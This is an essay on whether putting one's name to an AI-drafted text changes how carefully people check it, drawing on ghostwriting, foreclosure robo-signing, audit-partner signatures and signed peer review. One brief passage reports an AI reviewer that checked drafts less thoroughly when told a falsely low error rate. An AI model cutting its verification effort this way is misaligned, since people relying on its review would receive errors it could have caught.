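# Does signing an AI draft as your own change how carefully you check it?

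## What a signature on an AI draft does, and how checking is measured

People increasingly send AI-drafted text under their own names, including doctors writing to patients, lawyers filing court papers and office workers preparing memos and slides. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of workers in 47 countries in which more than half had passed off AI-generated material as their own. The usual defence is that a person still reads the draft and takes responsibility for it. That defence depends on what people do when they sign, which researchers can at least partly measure.

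Suppose a finance manager asks an AI tool to write her department's annual budget memo. She reads the tidy four-page draft, softens one sentence and emails it to the finance director with her name at the bottom. The travel figure on page three is wrong because the tool copied it from last year's file.

The director assumes that she wrote the memo. This is attribution, or what a text indicates to its recipients about who wrote it. He also assumes that she checked the figures, which is a matter of attestation. Auditors and lawyers often attest in an explicit signed statement, whereas an office email only implies attestation. If the travel money runs out in August, he will ask her to explain. This is accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's work to others and bear consequences for it.

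One name at the bottom of a page usually carries all of this together, but the parts separate easily. An auditor attests to accounts that somebody else prepared. The United Nations trade law commission drew a similar line in UNCITRAL's *Promoting confidence in electronic commerce* (2009): a person may sign to endorse authorship of a text, or to associate herself with a text that someone else wrote. (UNCITRAL uses "attribution" more broadly, for any link between a signer and the content.)

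Someone can also be accountable for a text that nobody has understood. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) describes a peer reviewer who submits model-generated objections that the reviewer can't evaluate or defend. The journal or conference can hold the reviewer responsible, but no person stands behind the criticism in any useful sense. Ye calls this "unowned judgment". The budget manager is in the same position if the director asks why travel spending stays flat and she doesn't know.

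### Two predictions about the signer

Lawyers have long thought that signing a document affects both the signer and the recipient. *The Signature in Law*, a history of signatures, describes a cautionary function, which prompts the signer to take care, and a protective function, which lets the recipient assume that the signer gave the content full attention. With an AI draft, the danger is that the signer becomes less careful over time while the recipient still assumes full attention.

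The accountability prediction is that people who sign an AI draft stay careful when checking it, because they expect to have to justify the text and want to find its faults before anyone else does. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, write that the pressure to explain oneself later makes people more self-critical and less inattentive, and that they put more effort into detecting errors. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, add that approving an AI tool's output may feel like signing off on one's own work, which would encourage a careful review.

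The economics points the same way. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through the arithmetic of checking for an AI reviewer whose instructions price each lookup at 3 minutes and each escaped error at 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking a whole draft takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes. If *q* is the chance that the draft contains an error, a full check pays when

600*q* > 27, that is, when *q* > 4.5%.

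Now suppose the checker bears only a tenth of the damage, because most of it falls on the recipient. A full check is then worthwhile for her only if 60*q* > 27, meaning the draft has a more than 45% chance of being wrong. Accountability shifts the damage from a missed error back onto the signer, so checking becomes worthwhile for her at a lower error rate.

Some people say they check AI output because they will have to answer for it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes. One wrote, "Always as I am responsible for the results." Others mentioned clients, company rules, or the fear of looking stupid when colleagues read the text. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), workers in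 Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses similarly described checking as a required step, especially when they would answer for the text to someone outside the business. These are all self-reports, and people probably overstate how much they check.

The rubber-stamping prediction is that people will sign without doing the check that the signature implies. Three independent mechanisms could cause this.

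Signing is routine, and if the manager's email program adds her name to every message, she never signs as a separate act. *The Signature in Law* notes that even a deliberate electronic signature suggests a weaker sense of personal involvement than a handwritten one. Incentives can also discourage checking. Fahn and Li argue that employees verify too little because employers reward visible documents, while verification is slow and largely invisible. HKU's *The Verification Shift* (2026) predicts that a reviewer whose employer mainly rewards speed will tend to approve work without properly checking it. These are arguments rather than measurements, though one of Kelley and colleagues' respondents made the same point: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

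An experiment also gives some reason to doubt that formality alone changes behaviour much. The legal theorist Lon Fuller proposed in 1941 that formalities such as seals and notarisation make people act with more commitment. Temple Law School's *A Fuller Understanding of Contractual Commitment* describes a test on about 2,000 online subjects, who divided money between two other people and could later back out and keep some of it. Formal contract language did not significantly affect whether they kept to the division, but a payment of between 25 cents and a dollar did. Keeping a promise differs from checking a memo, but the result fits the view that people respond more to stakes than to formality.

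The finished look of AI text may also affect how carefully people check it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with the company's model Claude. In the 1,209 where Claude produced a document, a piece of code or a similar product, users gave more instructions at the start, but they checked facts less often than in other conversations (by 3.7 percentage points) and questioned the model's reasoning less often (by 3.1 points). These differences are small, and the tasks also differed, so polish may not be the cause. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a related experiment in which people checking facts online put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The same people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, so low effort doesn't necessarily mean high trust. Automation bias is psychologists' term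 for the broader habit of substituting a machine's output for one's own checking, which they studied in cockpits long before chatbots.

Finally, a signature may make the recipient check less carefully. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people are largely unable to tell AI text from human text, and that they form overly positive impressions of a sender from written messages even though AI use is widespread. A director who believes that his manager wrote the memo will look for the mistakes that managers make, such as an optimistic forecast, and has little reason to wonder whether a figure or a source exists at all. How far recipients relax is a question for separate experiments, but if they do, the signature removes a check that disclosing the use of AI might have kept in place.

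Both predictions can therefore be right. A signature might make the manager read more carefully and the director less carefully, and the number of errors left in the draft would depend on which effect is larger.

### How researchers measure checking

The most direct way to measure checking is to put known errors into a draft, give it to participants and count how many they catch. Researchers describe the result with precision (P), the share of flagged passages that contain an error, and recall (R), the share of all the errors that the participant flagged.

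Suppose that the budget memo contains 10 planted errors. The manager flags 8 passages, and 5 of them are real errors. Then

- P = 5/8 = 0.625
- R = 5/10 = 0.5
- F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = (2 × 0.625 × 0.5)/1.125 = 0.56

F1 combines precision and recall, so a participant who does well on one by neglecting the other gets a low score. If the memo has 40 passages and the manager flags every one, her recall is a perfect 1, but her precision is 0.25 and her F1 only 0.4. For comparison, Wiles and colleagues gave finance and HR managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors, and those told that an AI tool had produced the drafts averaged an F1 of 0.48.

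F1 is an imperfect measure for studying signatures because it can rise even when the manager catches no more errors. If she flags the same 5 real errors but raises no false alarms, her score goes from 0.56 to 0.67, yet the director still receives a memo with the 5 errors she missed. Recall therefore matters most to him. Precision is still worth reporting, because false alarms take up the manager's time and may lead her to "correct" something that was right.

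A coarser measure is whether participants accept a draft they should reject. Le and Kunz call accepting AI output that contains errors a "false confirmation decision". The measure suits short texts with one serious mistake, but it can't distinguish someone who missed everything from someone who noticed a problem and accepted the draft anyway.

Edits are easier to collect because software can count them, but they are harder to interpret. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers editing scientific abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters on average in AI-generated abstracts than in human-written ones. That could mean that they read the AI text less closely, or that it needed less work. Participants with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more than the human-written ones. An edit count also mixes style with substance. Replacing "utilise" with "use" twenty times adds more to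 the count than correcting a wrong figure, which may take a single keystroke.

Time spent is a similarly flawed measure of checking. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught 32% of planted defects with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Its first lookup landed on the defective line about twice as often as a random one would have, so a short, well-aimed check can be quite effective. Human experts may also be able to check this way. In *A-SAW* (2026), 13 software practitioners reviewed AI-drafted documents about a program's structure, and nine found or suspected at least one concrete error. The other four all lacked both knowledge of the feature and time for the review. The sample is too small to show which mattered more.

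A brief check may also be sensible. If the manager's tool gets 2 memos in 100 wrong, then with the times given above, a full check takes 27 minutes and saves an expected 12. Logs also miss some checking. Anthropic points out that users may run the code, show the draft to a colleague or compare a claim with what they already know, and none of this appears in the conversation. Few edits and little time are therefore weak evidence of poor checking unless someone has also counted the errors that got through.

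### The trial that would settle it

In a direct test, experimenters would give the same flawed AI-drafted memos to a few hundred people who review such documents at work, randomly assigned to three groups. The author group sends the memos under their own names without mentioning AI. The reviewer group sends them with a line saying that an AI drafted them and the sender reviewed them. The unsigned group corrects the memos and passes them on without a name. The experimenters count the errors that remain, then count again after a second set of participants, acting as recipients, reads what each group sent and marks whatever they doubt.

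Counting the errors left after recipients check the memo could reverse the result from counting only those the signers removed, so researchers who stopped at the signers could recommend the worse arrangement. Suppose a memo has 10 planted errors. The author group removes 6, and recipients who believe that a person wrote the memo find 1 of the other 4, so 3 survive. The reviewer group removes only 5, but its recipients know about the AI and find 3 of the remaining 5, so 2 survive.

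Some refinements would be worth the money. The author and reviewer groups differ in the role they sign for and in what recipients learn about the use of AI, so a fourth group that signs as reviewer without mentioning AI would help to separate the two. Telling half of each group that someone will ask them to justify the memo would separate the effect of signing from the effect of expecting to answer for it. Recipients in different groups read different corrected texts, so some of them should get the original flawed draft under each label. The experiment should also control what participants believe about the tool. *Counting the Bandages* reports that its AI reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft when told that the error rate was 3%, though it was really 30%.

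No published trial seems to combine all of this, but several studies cover parts of it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Fiona Draxler and colleagues had participants fill in the author field of an upload form for an AI-written text, which is a workable version of signing as author. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score and varied whether the label said the score came from a human or an AI. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a real case of signing as reviewer, in which a named expert checks university study materials and a label discloses both the AI and the check. The label is meant to prompt students to scrutinise the text rather than excuse them from doing so, and the recipient half of the trial would test whether it does.

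The closest evidence on accountability alone is a trial by Liu and Wu (2026), *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomised 96 physicians to different statements about who was responsible, then had each diagnose ten written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% right, against 59.2% in the control group. Those who saw cues about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI got 71.7% right. With only 24 people per group, the trial can't rule out an effect of full responsibility, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 8.9 percentage points to a gain of 9.8. The task also differed from signing a draft, because the physicians made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, while a signer starts from the AI's version. A signature trial with equally variable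 scores would need about 160 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

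## Signing what someone else wrote before AI: ghostwriters, law clerks and foreclosure affidavits

People signed text written by others long before AI, and some of these arrangements raise few objections. Presidents deliver speeches written by staff. A company's communications department often writes the first draft of the chief executive's letter to shareholders. In US courts, law clerks, often recent law graduates, draft many of the opinions that judges sign. But a student who hands in somebody else's essay can fail the course, and a professor who signs a paper written by a drug company's writer risks a scandal.

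### When a ghostwriter is acceptable

Part of the difference is whether the audience expects a ghostwriter. Lawyers know about clerks, and most voters know that politicians employ speechwriters. But expectation can't be the whole explanation, because if a university announced that anybody might have written its students' essays, nobody would be fooled, but the grades would be worthless.

A grade is supposed to show what the student can do, so the student has to have written the essay. Reading a bought essay closely and agreeing with every word isn't enough. Medical papers are similar, because doctors take a professor's name as a sign that an independent expert has examined the data. But a letter to shareholders mainly commits the company to what it says, and it does that equally well whoever wrote it.

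The signer's contribution to the work also matters. A judge normally decides the case, gives the clerk the result and the main reasons, and edits the draft. The losing side's lawyers then read the opinion closely and can often appeal. Even with these checks, some judges have since signed orders containing AI errors that came from their staff.

Ernest Bormann, a scholar of speech communication, argued in *Ethics of Ghostwritten Speeches* (1961) that ghostwriting is deceptive and therefore unethical. He reasoned that voters get to know a candidate largely through what he says. If the wit and learning in a speech belong to a hired writer, voters form a false impression of the candidate. Defenders reply that listeners know about speechwriters, and that a busy leader can sincerely mean words that someone else wrote.

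Bormann's argument seems stronger for a candidate's character than for policy. Voters who admire ghostwritten jokes get the wrong idea of the candidate, but a ghostwritten promise to cut taxes doesn't mislead them if the candidate intends to keep it.

### Does adopting a text require reading it?

Compton, writing for people who teach speechwriting, lists ownership, credibility and accuracy among its ethical problems. Bormann's objection concerns the first two. Of the three, only accuracy depends on checking, and on that point speeches are a misleading precedent for signed memos, because a speaker who uses the script has to read every word of it aloud. Speechwriters notice when a speaker departs from the script. Pro Rhetoric's *From “Oratorical Inflation” … to Rhetorical Recession?* quotes one in Washington whose pet peeve was a speaker who delivered the first line or two and ad-libbed the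 rest.

Working closely with the writer also helps, because a speaker who has discussed the content knows what should be in the draft and is more likely to notice where it differs. *Ghostwritten speeches* argues that scholars have concentrated on the ethics of ghostwriting and should also study it as a process and a relationship.

For text that nobody reads aloud, the answer depends on whether the text states facts. An executive can authorise 500 thank-you letters without reading them, and the thanks are genuine if she wanted to thank those people. But if each letter also gives the date of a delivery, her sincerity doesn't make the date right. To vouch for the dates, she must either check them or have good reason to think that somebody else did. Relying on somebody else is normal, and no minister recalculates every figure in a government report. But it works only if someone in the chain actually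 checked.

The law often doesn't require people to read what they sign. Contract law generally holds people to documents they signed unread, so a signature on a contract means the signer accepts the risk of what it contains.

An old office convention was more candid. When a busy doctor or executive dictated a letter and didn't check the typed version, the secretary would add "dictated but not read" at the bottom. In the terms used earlier, the sender kept the attribution but declined the attestation. The recipient knew that the words were the sender's but hadn't been checked, and that an odd dose or a missing "not" was a reason to telephone. Signing an AI draft without reading it is worse in both respects, because the sender neither wrote the words nor warns anyone that she hasn't checked them.

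### Ghosts and guests in medical journals

Research on medical authorship distinguishes ghost authors, who did substantial work on a paper but aren't listed on it, from honorary authors, who are listed without having done enough. Quaia and Crimi (2021) explain in *Honorary Authorship* that some honorary authors are listed simply because they hold senior positions in the department. When a professor signs a company writer's draft, the paper can have both a ghost and an honorary author.

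*Transgression in scientific communication* describes an earlier study of medical journals that found honorary authors on 19% of articles, ghost authors on 11%, and both on 2%. Articles that a company drafted and a professor merely signed should fall in that 2%. The true share may be higher, because those professors have good reason not to admit it.

Honorary authorship is also common outside medicine. In *And the credit goes to …*, about 43% of roughly 1,880 social science papers had at least one honorary author by medical journals' criteria, while only 3.4% had a ghost author. Social scientists may follow different authorship conventions, so the 43% figure probably overstates deliberate rule-breaking. Still, 134 of the named authors had contributed nothing to the project.

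The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires authors to contribute substantially to the research, draft the text or revise it critically, and approve the final version. In 2013 it added a fourth requirement, that authors agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, including questions about its accuracy. Journals now cite this requirement when they refuse to list AI tools as authors.

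The editors were therefore relying on something like the accountability prediction. It's hard to tell whether they were right. Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues (2024), in *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, reached the conclusion in their title more than a decade after the change. Ignorance of the rules doesn't seem to be the main reason, at least in pain medicine. Matawlie, Arjun Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Honorary authorship in high-impact journals in anaesthesia and pain medicine*, found that 81.3% of their respondents knew the ICMJE guidelines, although only 22% of those they contacted replied. None of these surveys measured how closely anybody read the manuscript, and an author can also sign an agreement to be accountable without reading it.

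### The foreclosure affidavits

The best-documented case of signing without reading comes from the US foreclosure crisis. The federal housing department's inspector general counted 23 states and other jurisdictions where a lender had to go to court to take a borrower's home. The mortgage servicer, the company that collects the payments, usually asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. Instead of calling a witness, it filed an affidavit in which an employee swore from personal knowledge that the borrower owed the money. Cox (2010) points out in *Foreclosed Justice* that when the homeowner didn't contest the request, this affidavit was the only evidence the judge had.

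Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, where he led a team of 14. Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010) records the routine he described under oath that June. Outside lawyers wrote the affidavit and filled in the amounts. His team printed it and stamped his name on it. Stephan compared the borrower's name and the main figures with a computer screen, signed the affidavit and handed it back. A notary later certified it, although he hadn't appeared before the notary.

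He checked the figures and due dates, but he read none of the other paragraphs and never looked at the exhibits, which he swore in the affidavit were true copies. He agreed that he didn't know whether anything else in the affidavit was true, though he knew that judges relied on these documents.

Stephan estimated that each summary judgment affidavit took him five to ten minutes, and said he received about 400 documents a day, which allows an average of 72 seconds each in an eight-hour day. The 400 included deeds and other papers that may have gone faster. (The inspector general's later summary calls them all affidavits, which the deposition doesn't support.) Even so, 96 affidavits at five minutes each would have filled the day, leaving no time for the other 304 documents.

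In Palm Beach County Circuit Court's *The Deposition of Erica A. Johnson-Seck* (2009), Johnson-Seck, a vice president at OneWest Bank, estimated that she signed 750 documents a week and spent no more than 30 seconds on each. She put her signing time at perhaps ten minutes a day, which works out at four seconds per document. She had shortened her signature to an "E". When the lawyer asked whether she took any oath when signing a sworn document, she asked what a sworn document was.

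At Wells Fargo, Xee Moua testified that she had signed as many as 500 documents in two hours. According to Fortune (2010), she conceded that she had neither verified the information nor understood the statements. Other signers at the bank told federal investigators that they signed up to 600 documents a day, as HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) reports. (HUD is the housing department.)

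| Signer | Documents | Signing time | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan, GMAC | about 400 a day | 8 hours (assumed) | 72 seconds |
| Busiest signers, Wells Fargo | up to 600 a day | 8 hours (assumed) | 48 seconds |
| Moua, Wells Fargo | up to 500 | 2 hours | 14 seconds |
| Johnson-Seck, OneWest | about 150 a day | 10 minutes | 4 seconds |

Assuming eight-hour days overstates the time some of these people spent signing, since they had other duties. The figures also rest on the signers' own estimates. Shipping logs provide firmer numbers for one Bank of America manager, who signed 67,908 documents in two years, or 93 a day including weekends, according to Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit*. She had notarised her own signature on two of the documents.

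It's less clear how many of the documents were wrong. Servicers told ProPublica that their records were largely accurate and that the affidavits contained errors of form. GAO, Congress's audit office, gave them some support. It reported that regulators who reviewed 14 servicers found pervasive problems with documents, but no widespread foreclosures that shouldn't have gone ahead.

However, a borrower can be in default and still owe less than the affidavit says. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) found unsupported or mathematically inaccurate debt amounts at two of the five largest servicers. Cox estimated that servicers lost more than 75% of the time when lawyers in his network and at Maine's legal aid service opposed summary judgment, though the servicers' cases may have been unusually weak. Nobody planted errors in the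 affidavits, so nobody can calculate what share of errors the signers caught. The depositions are strong evidence that people didn't read what they signed, but much weaker evidence of how many mistakes got through as a result.

### How it came out

Thomas Cox, a retired bank lawyer who volunteered to help homeowners in Maine, questioned Stephan in the case of one homeowner, Nicolle Bradbury. He then sent the transcript to lawyers fighting GMAC foreclosures in other states. GMAC asked the court to restrict the transcript and to penalise Cox for its "malicious dissemination". The judge refused, and in September 2010 GMAC announced a halt to evictions and to sales of foreclosed homes.

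GMAC already knew about the practice. In 2006 a Florida judge had found that the company submitted false testimony in an affidavit of the same kind, and ordered it to prove that it had changed its procedures. GMAC filed a policy directive from its legal staff. According to Cox, the company never followed it, and the employee who had signed the false affidavit later became Stephan's supervisor. In December 2009 another Florida lawyer got Stephan to describe his routine, again without much effect. Being questioned doesn't seem to have changed Stephan's habits either. Seven weeks after the Maine deposition, he certified that GMAC owned a loan that Freddie Mac listed on its website as its own.

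In February 2012 the five largest servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012) lists about $20 billion in relief for borrowers, such as smaller loan balances, and $5 billion in cash. The total covered deceptive loan modifications as well as robo-signing, and $1 billion of it settled a separate investigation of Bank of America.

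### Why the oath didn't make anyone read

Few signatures carry a more explicit duty than one on an affidavit. The signer swears to personal knowledge, and lying under oath is a crime. If having a duty were enough to make signers check carefully, the people who signed foreclosure affidavits should have been among the most careful anywhere.

The most obvious obstacle to checking was volume. In March 2008 a Wells Fargo manager emailed signers that documents would arrive at 9 a.m. and had to be signed by noon, and suggested that they set aside 30 minutes a day, though they often had more than 100 affidavits to sign. A midlevel manager later planned a two-week trial in which she and her staff would read and verify every affidavit before signing it, to show how many people the job needed. Within days the backlog was so large that senior management noticed and told her to go back to signing unread.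 The HUD Office of Inspector General also found a few employees who verified the data, and they had signed very few affidavits. AI could create the same problem in other offices, because it speeds up drafting far more than careful reading.

The signers also had little reason to expect anyone to check their work. Cox estimated that fewer than 6% of Maine homeowners who needed a lawyer could get one. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes, and an error found by a homeowner's lawyer takes up 600 minutes of the servicer's time. If every homeowner had a lawyer who found every error, checking would save the servicer time whenever more than 3.3% of affidavits were wrong. If only 6% had such a lawyer, it would save time only when more than 56% were wrong.

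The companies' internal checks did little to make up for this. OneWest had once reviewed all its affidavits of debt for accuracy, but Johnson-Seck testified that it had cut this to 10% because it found relatively few errors. The Federal Reserve told the House Financial Services Committee that servicers' internal audits had failed to identify specific weaknesses in their foreclosure work.

Stephan's pay didn't depend on how many documents he signed, so greed is a poor explanation for his speed. He believed he was following GMAC's procedures, and he probably was. When somebody did find a false affidavit, the company usually paid. In the Bradbury case, the court ordered Fannie Mae, which had brought the foreclosure, to pay nearly $24,000 in legal fees, according to the Press Herald. Maine's highest court upheld the decision, including the refusal to hold GMAC in contempt, according to *Federal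 Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* on Justia. As of July 2011, prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over robo-signing, ProPublica reported.

Everyone involved could also believe that someone else had checked the documents. In Palm Beach County Circuit Court's *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), Stephan agreed that he took documents at face value because his team had checked them. He then explained that the team didn't verify the information because it relied on the outside lawyers. Cox noted that the lawyers left the signer's name blank when they drafted the affidavit, so they can't have known whether the signer would know anything about the loan.

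The accountability prediction concerns people who expect to have to justify a text, so none of this refutes it. Stephan was legally answerable for thousands of affidavits a month and had to explain himself in three depositions. His case shows that a signer can have a serious legal duty and still hardly expect to answer for any particular document.

The settlement's remedies fit this reading. The affidavits had always claimed personal knowledge, so stronger wording would have added little. According to the HUD Office of Inspector General, the court judgments required servicers to train and supervise their signers and ensure they had reviewed evidence of the default. The settlement also appointed an independent monitor to check the servicers' compliance. Penalties still fell on the companies, and the monitor could impose up to $1 million per violation, or $5 million for some repeat violations.

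## Names on audits, peer reviews and honesty pledges: what signing changed

The foreclosure depositions can't show what a signature adds, because no comparable group of employees processed the same affidavits without signing them. Audits and peer reviews allow a better comparison, because people who already did the work had to start putting their own names to it, and researchers compared the results with and without the names.

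### The audit partner's own name

Companies pay an outside accounting firm to examine their annual accounts and give an opinion on them. One partner at the firm leads the audit, but junior staff do much of the work. The partner is in a similar position to a manager who signs an AI draft, because both vouch for material they largely didn't prepare.

Partners in many countries used to sign the audit report with the firm's name only. A 2006 EU directive changed this, and in the UK the responsible partner had to sign in their own name for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. The rule is useful to researchers because the same person still signed the same kind of report, but readers could now see who that person was.

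Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the first year under the signature rule with the year before. They expected named partners to do more work, gather more persuasive evidence and be firmer with clients, according to an excerpt in Posner's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*.

Outsiders can't see how carefully an auditor worked, so the study relies on indirect signs, mainly abnormal accruals. Accruals are adjustments to a company's profit that depend partly on estimates, such as how much of the money customers owe will be paid. Researchers use the company's sales and assets to predict how large these adjustments should be, and they call the unexplained remainder abnormal. A large remainder may mean that managers manipulated the profit and the auditor let them, or that the company had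 an unusual year.

After the rule took effect, abnormal accruals fell and fewer companies reached an earnings threshold that managers might have adjusted the figures to meet. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which contain a formal reservation about the accounts, and earnings became more informative to investors. Comparisons with similar companies in the US and elsewhere in Europe generally supported the view that UK audits had improved.

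Average audit fees also rose by about 0.2%, from $475,900 before the rule to $477,000 after it, according to the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. Higher fees would make sense if partners were doing more work. But the increase was statistically significant only after adjusting for differences between clients and auditors, so the finding depends heavily on those adjustments being right.

### No change in the Netherlands, and little in the US

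The Netherlands required audit partners to sign personally before the UK did, and Dutch partners had no tradition of doing so. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch audits from before and after the change with each other and with UK audits from before the UK rule. They detected no substantial change on several measures. Their power tests, which estimate how large an effect the study could have missed, suggest that any real effect was too small to matter economically.

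In 2009, the US regulator proposed that audit partners sign reports in their own names. Accounting firms objected that this would expose partners to lawsuits without improving audits, and after six years of argument the regulator adopted a weaker rule. Partners still sign with the firm's name, but for reports issued from 31 January 2017, the firm must name the partner on a separate online form within 35 days of the report's first filing.

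Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What’s in a Name?*, tested this rule with a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at companies with newly named partners) − (change at comparison companies)

Suppose abnormal accruals fall from 6% to 5% of assets at companies whose audit partners are newly named. In a simple before-and-after study, the whole percentage point would count as the rule's effect. But if abnormal accruals also fall from 6% to 5% at companies that the rule didn't affect, comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of zero.

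One comparison group was large companies that had already named their audit partner in annual meeting materials on their websites. Another was companies whose audit reports came out shortly before the rule began. Neither group is a perfect comparison. For example, few people may have noticed a name in an archived webcast, so those partners may not have felt publicly identified.

The results depended heavily on the method. In the before-and-after comparison, abnormal accruals fell and audit fees rose. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, also reported better audits and higher fees in the first year. But once Cunningham and colleagues subtracted the change at the comparison companies, eight of their nine measures of audit quality showed no significant effect. On the ninth, companies became quicker to recognise bad news in their earnings.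 Fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to the other comparison group.

In the UK study's comparison with companies abroad, abnormal accruals fell by an estimated 0.041, or about 4% of assets. The US result wasn't statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. The US rule may therefore have led to a small improvement, but one as large as the UK estimate is very unlikely.

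### Why the audit studies disagree

Other events at the time could explain part of the UK result. Several other audit and reporting rules took effect alongside the signature requirement, and the financial crisis was under way. Comparing UK companies with companies abroad controls only for events that affected both groups equally. Carcello and Li couldn't rule out that the other rules had caused the improvement.

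Another possibility is that partners were already accountable. Their firms review their performance, regulators inspect their work, and clients' shareholders can sue. The big accounting firms made this argument before the US rule took effect. They had an interest in avoiding liability, but the results mostly support them. The UK prohibits class actions, so partners there may have had less to fear from the courts and more room to improve. Blay and colleagues suggested that Dutch partners also had enough accountability already. This explanation is hard to test, since almost any null result fits it after the fact.

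The US rule may also have been too weak. Some investor groups argued that a name on a separate form would affect a partner less than signing the report. But Dutch partners did sign the report, and their audits didn't measurably change either.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether naming audit partners or having them sign improves audits. Brown, Gissel and Vitalis (2018) found that audits in a simulated market were better when participants knew the partner's identity. Cianci and colleagues (2017), cited in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, found that naming or signing made auditors more willing to let a client understate its losses in write-downs.

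A personal name probably adds little to audits that already face this much scrutiny. The UK estimate is the outlier, and it comes from an unusually turbulent period. An office worker who signs an AI-drafted memo has no inspector and seldom risks a lawsuit, so a name could matter more there, but we can't tell from the audit studies whether it does.

The UK rule may also have affected recipients. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information Environment* (2017) reports that more financial analysts followed UK companies after the rule, compared with companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners already signed. This comparison controls for the crisis better than a simple before-and-after one would, but it doesn't control for the other UK rules. If the signature did attract the analysts, they may have been responding to a small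 or nonexistent improvement in audits.

### Reviewers who had to sign

Before a scientific journal publishes a paper, it usually asks other researchers to look for faults. Traditionally, the editor knows who these reviewers are but the authors don't. In the late 1990s the BMJ, a large British medical journal, began testing whether reviewers should sign their reviews.

In the trial most relevant to AI drafts, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) planted eight weaknesses in a paper the BMJ had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, some of whom had to sign their reports. The 221 who replied commented on an average of only two of the eight. The two groups that signed averaged 1.7 and 1.8, while those that didn't sign averaged between 1.9 and 2.1. These differences weren't statistically significant, and they don't suggest that signing helped reviewers find mistakes.

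Three other trials used real submissions and rated each review on a five-point scale.

| Trial | Who learned the reviewer's name | Quality of reviews | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ, 1999 | Authors | 3.09 signed, 3.06 anonymous | No significant difference |
| *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2000 | Authors | About 0.2 points higher when signed | Longer when signed |
| BMJ, 2010 | Possibly anyone online, as well as authors | 0.04 points apart, not significant | 25 minutes longer when reviews might go online |

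In the 1999 trial, van Rooyen and colleagues sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and randomly chose which one would be identified to the authors. According to ASAPbio, a group that promotes open publishing in the life sciences, naming reviewers had no important effect on the quality of their reviews, their recommendations or the time they took. But it did put some reviewers off, with about 35% of those asked to be identified declining to review, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous.

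The psychiatry trial, by Walsh and colleagues, is the main evidence on the other side. They asked reviewers whether they would sign their reviews, and 76% agreed. They then randomised 408 manuscripts among the willing reviewers. Signed reviews were better, more courteous and more likely to recommend publication. The trial didn't test the quarter of reviewers who refused, some of whom might have written blander reviews if forced to sign.

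The two results are closer than they look. The 1999 trial's confidence interval includes signed reviews being up to 0.19 points better, which is close to what Walsh and colleagues found.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals* (2016) identified seven randomised trials of open reviewing. Pooling the comparable ones showed a small improvement in review quality of 0.14 standard deviations. Scores in the 1999 trial had a standard deviation of about 0.7, so this would be roughly a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a later survey of the research, describes the effects on quality as neutral to positive.

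A better score doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers caught more errors. The rating form in the BMJ trials also includes credit for constructive comments, and reviewers who know they will be named have good reason to be constructive. Signed reviews in one set of journals were 15% longer on average, but reviewers there chose whether to sign, and more diligent reviewers may have been more willing to sign.

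The last trial in the table tested publicity rather than signing. By then, the BMJ's reviewers were signing the reports that went to authors. In *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers …*, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) told half of the reviewers that their signed report might also appear on the journal's website. The trial included 471 reviewers, 541 authors and 12 editors.

Reviewers who expected that their reviews might be published spent an extra 25 minutes on them, but the reviews were not measurably better. They may have used the time to polish their wording or look up references in case a reader challenged them.

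More than half of the reviewers the journal approached for this trial declined. ASAPbio links this to the possibility of online posting, but reviewers decided before they knew which group they would be in, so the trial has no separate refusal rate for each group. The BMJ still favoured open review. According to EASE's *Open peer review* (2011), a summary from an association of science editors, it believed that the ethical arguments outweighed any disadvantage. An author may well deserve to know who criticised their paper, even if signing doesn't make the criticism more accurate.

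### The retracted study about signing first

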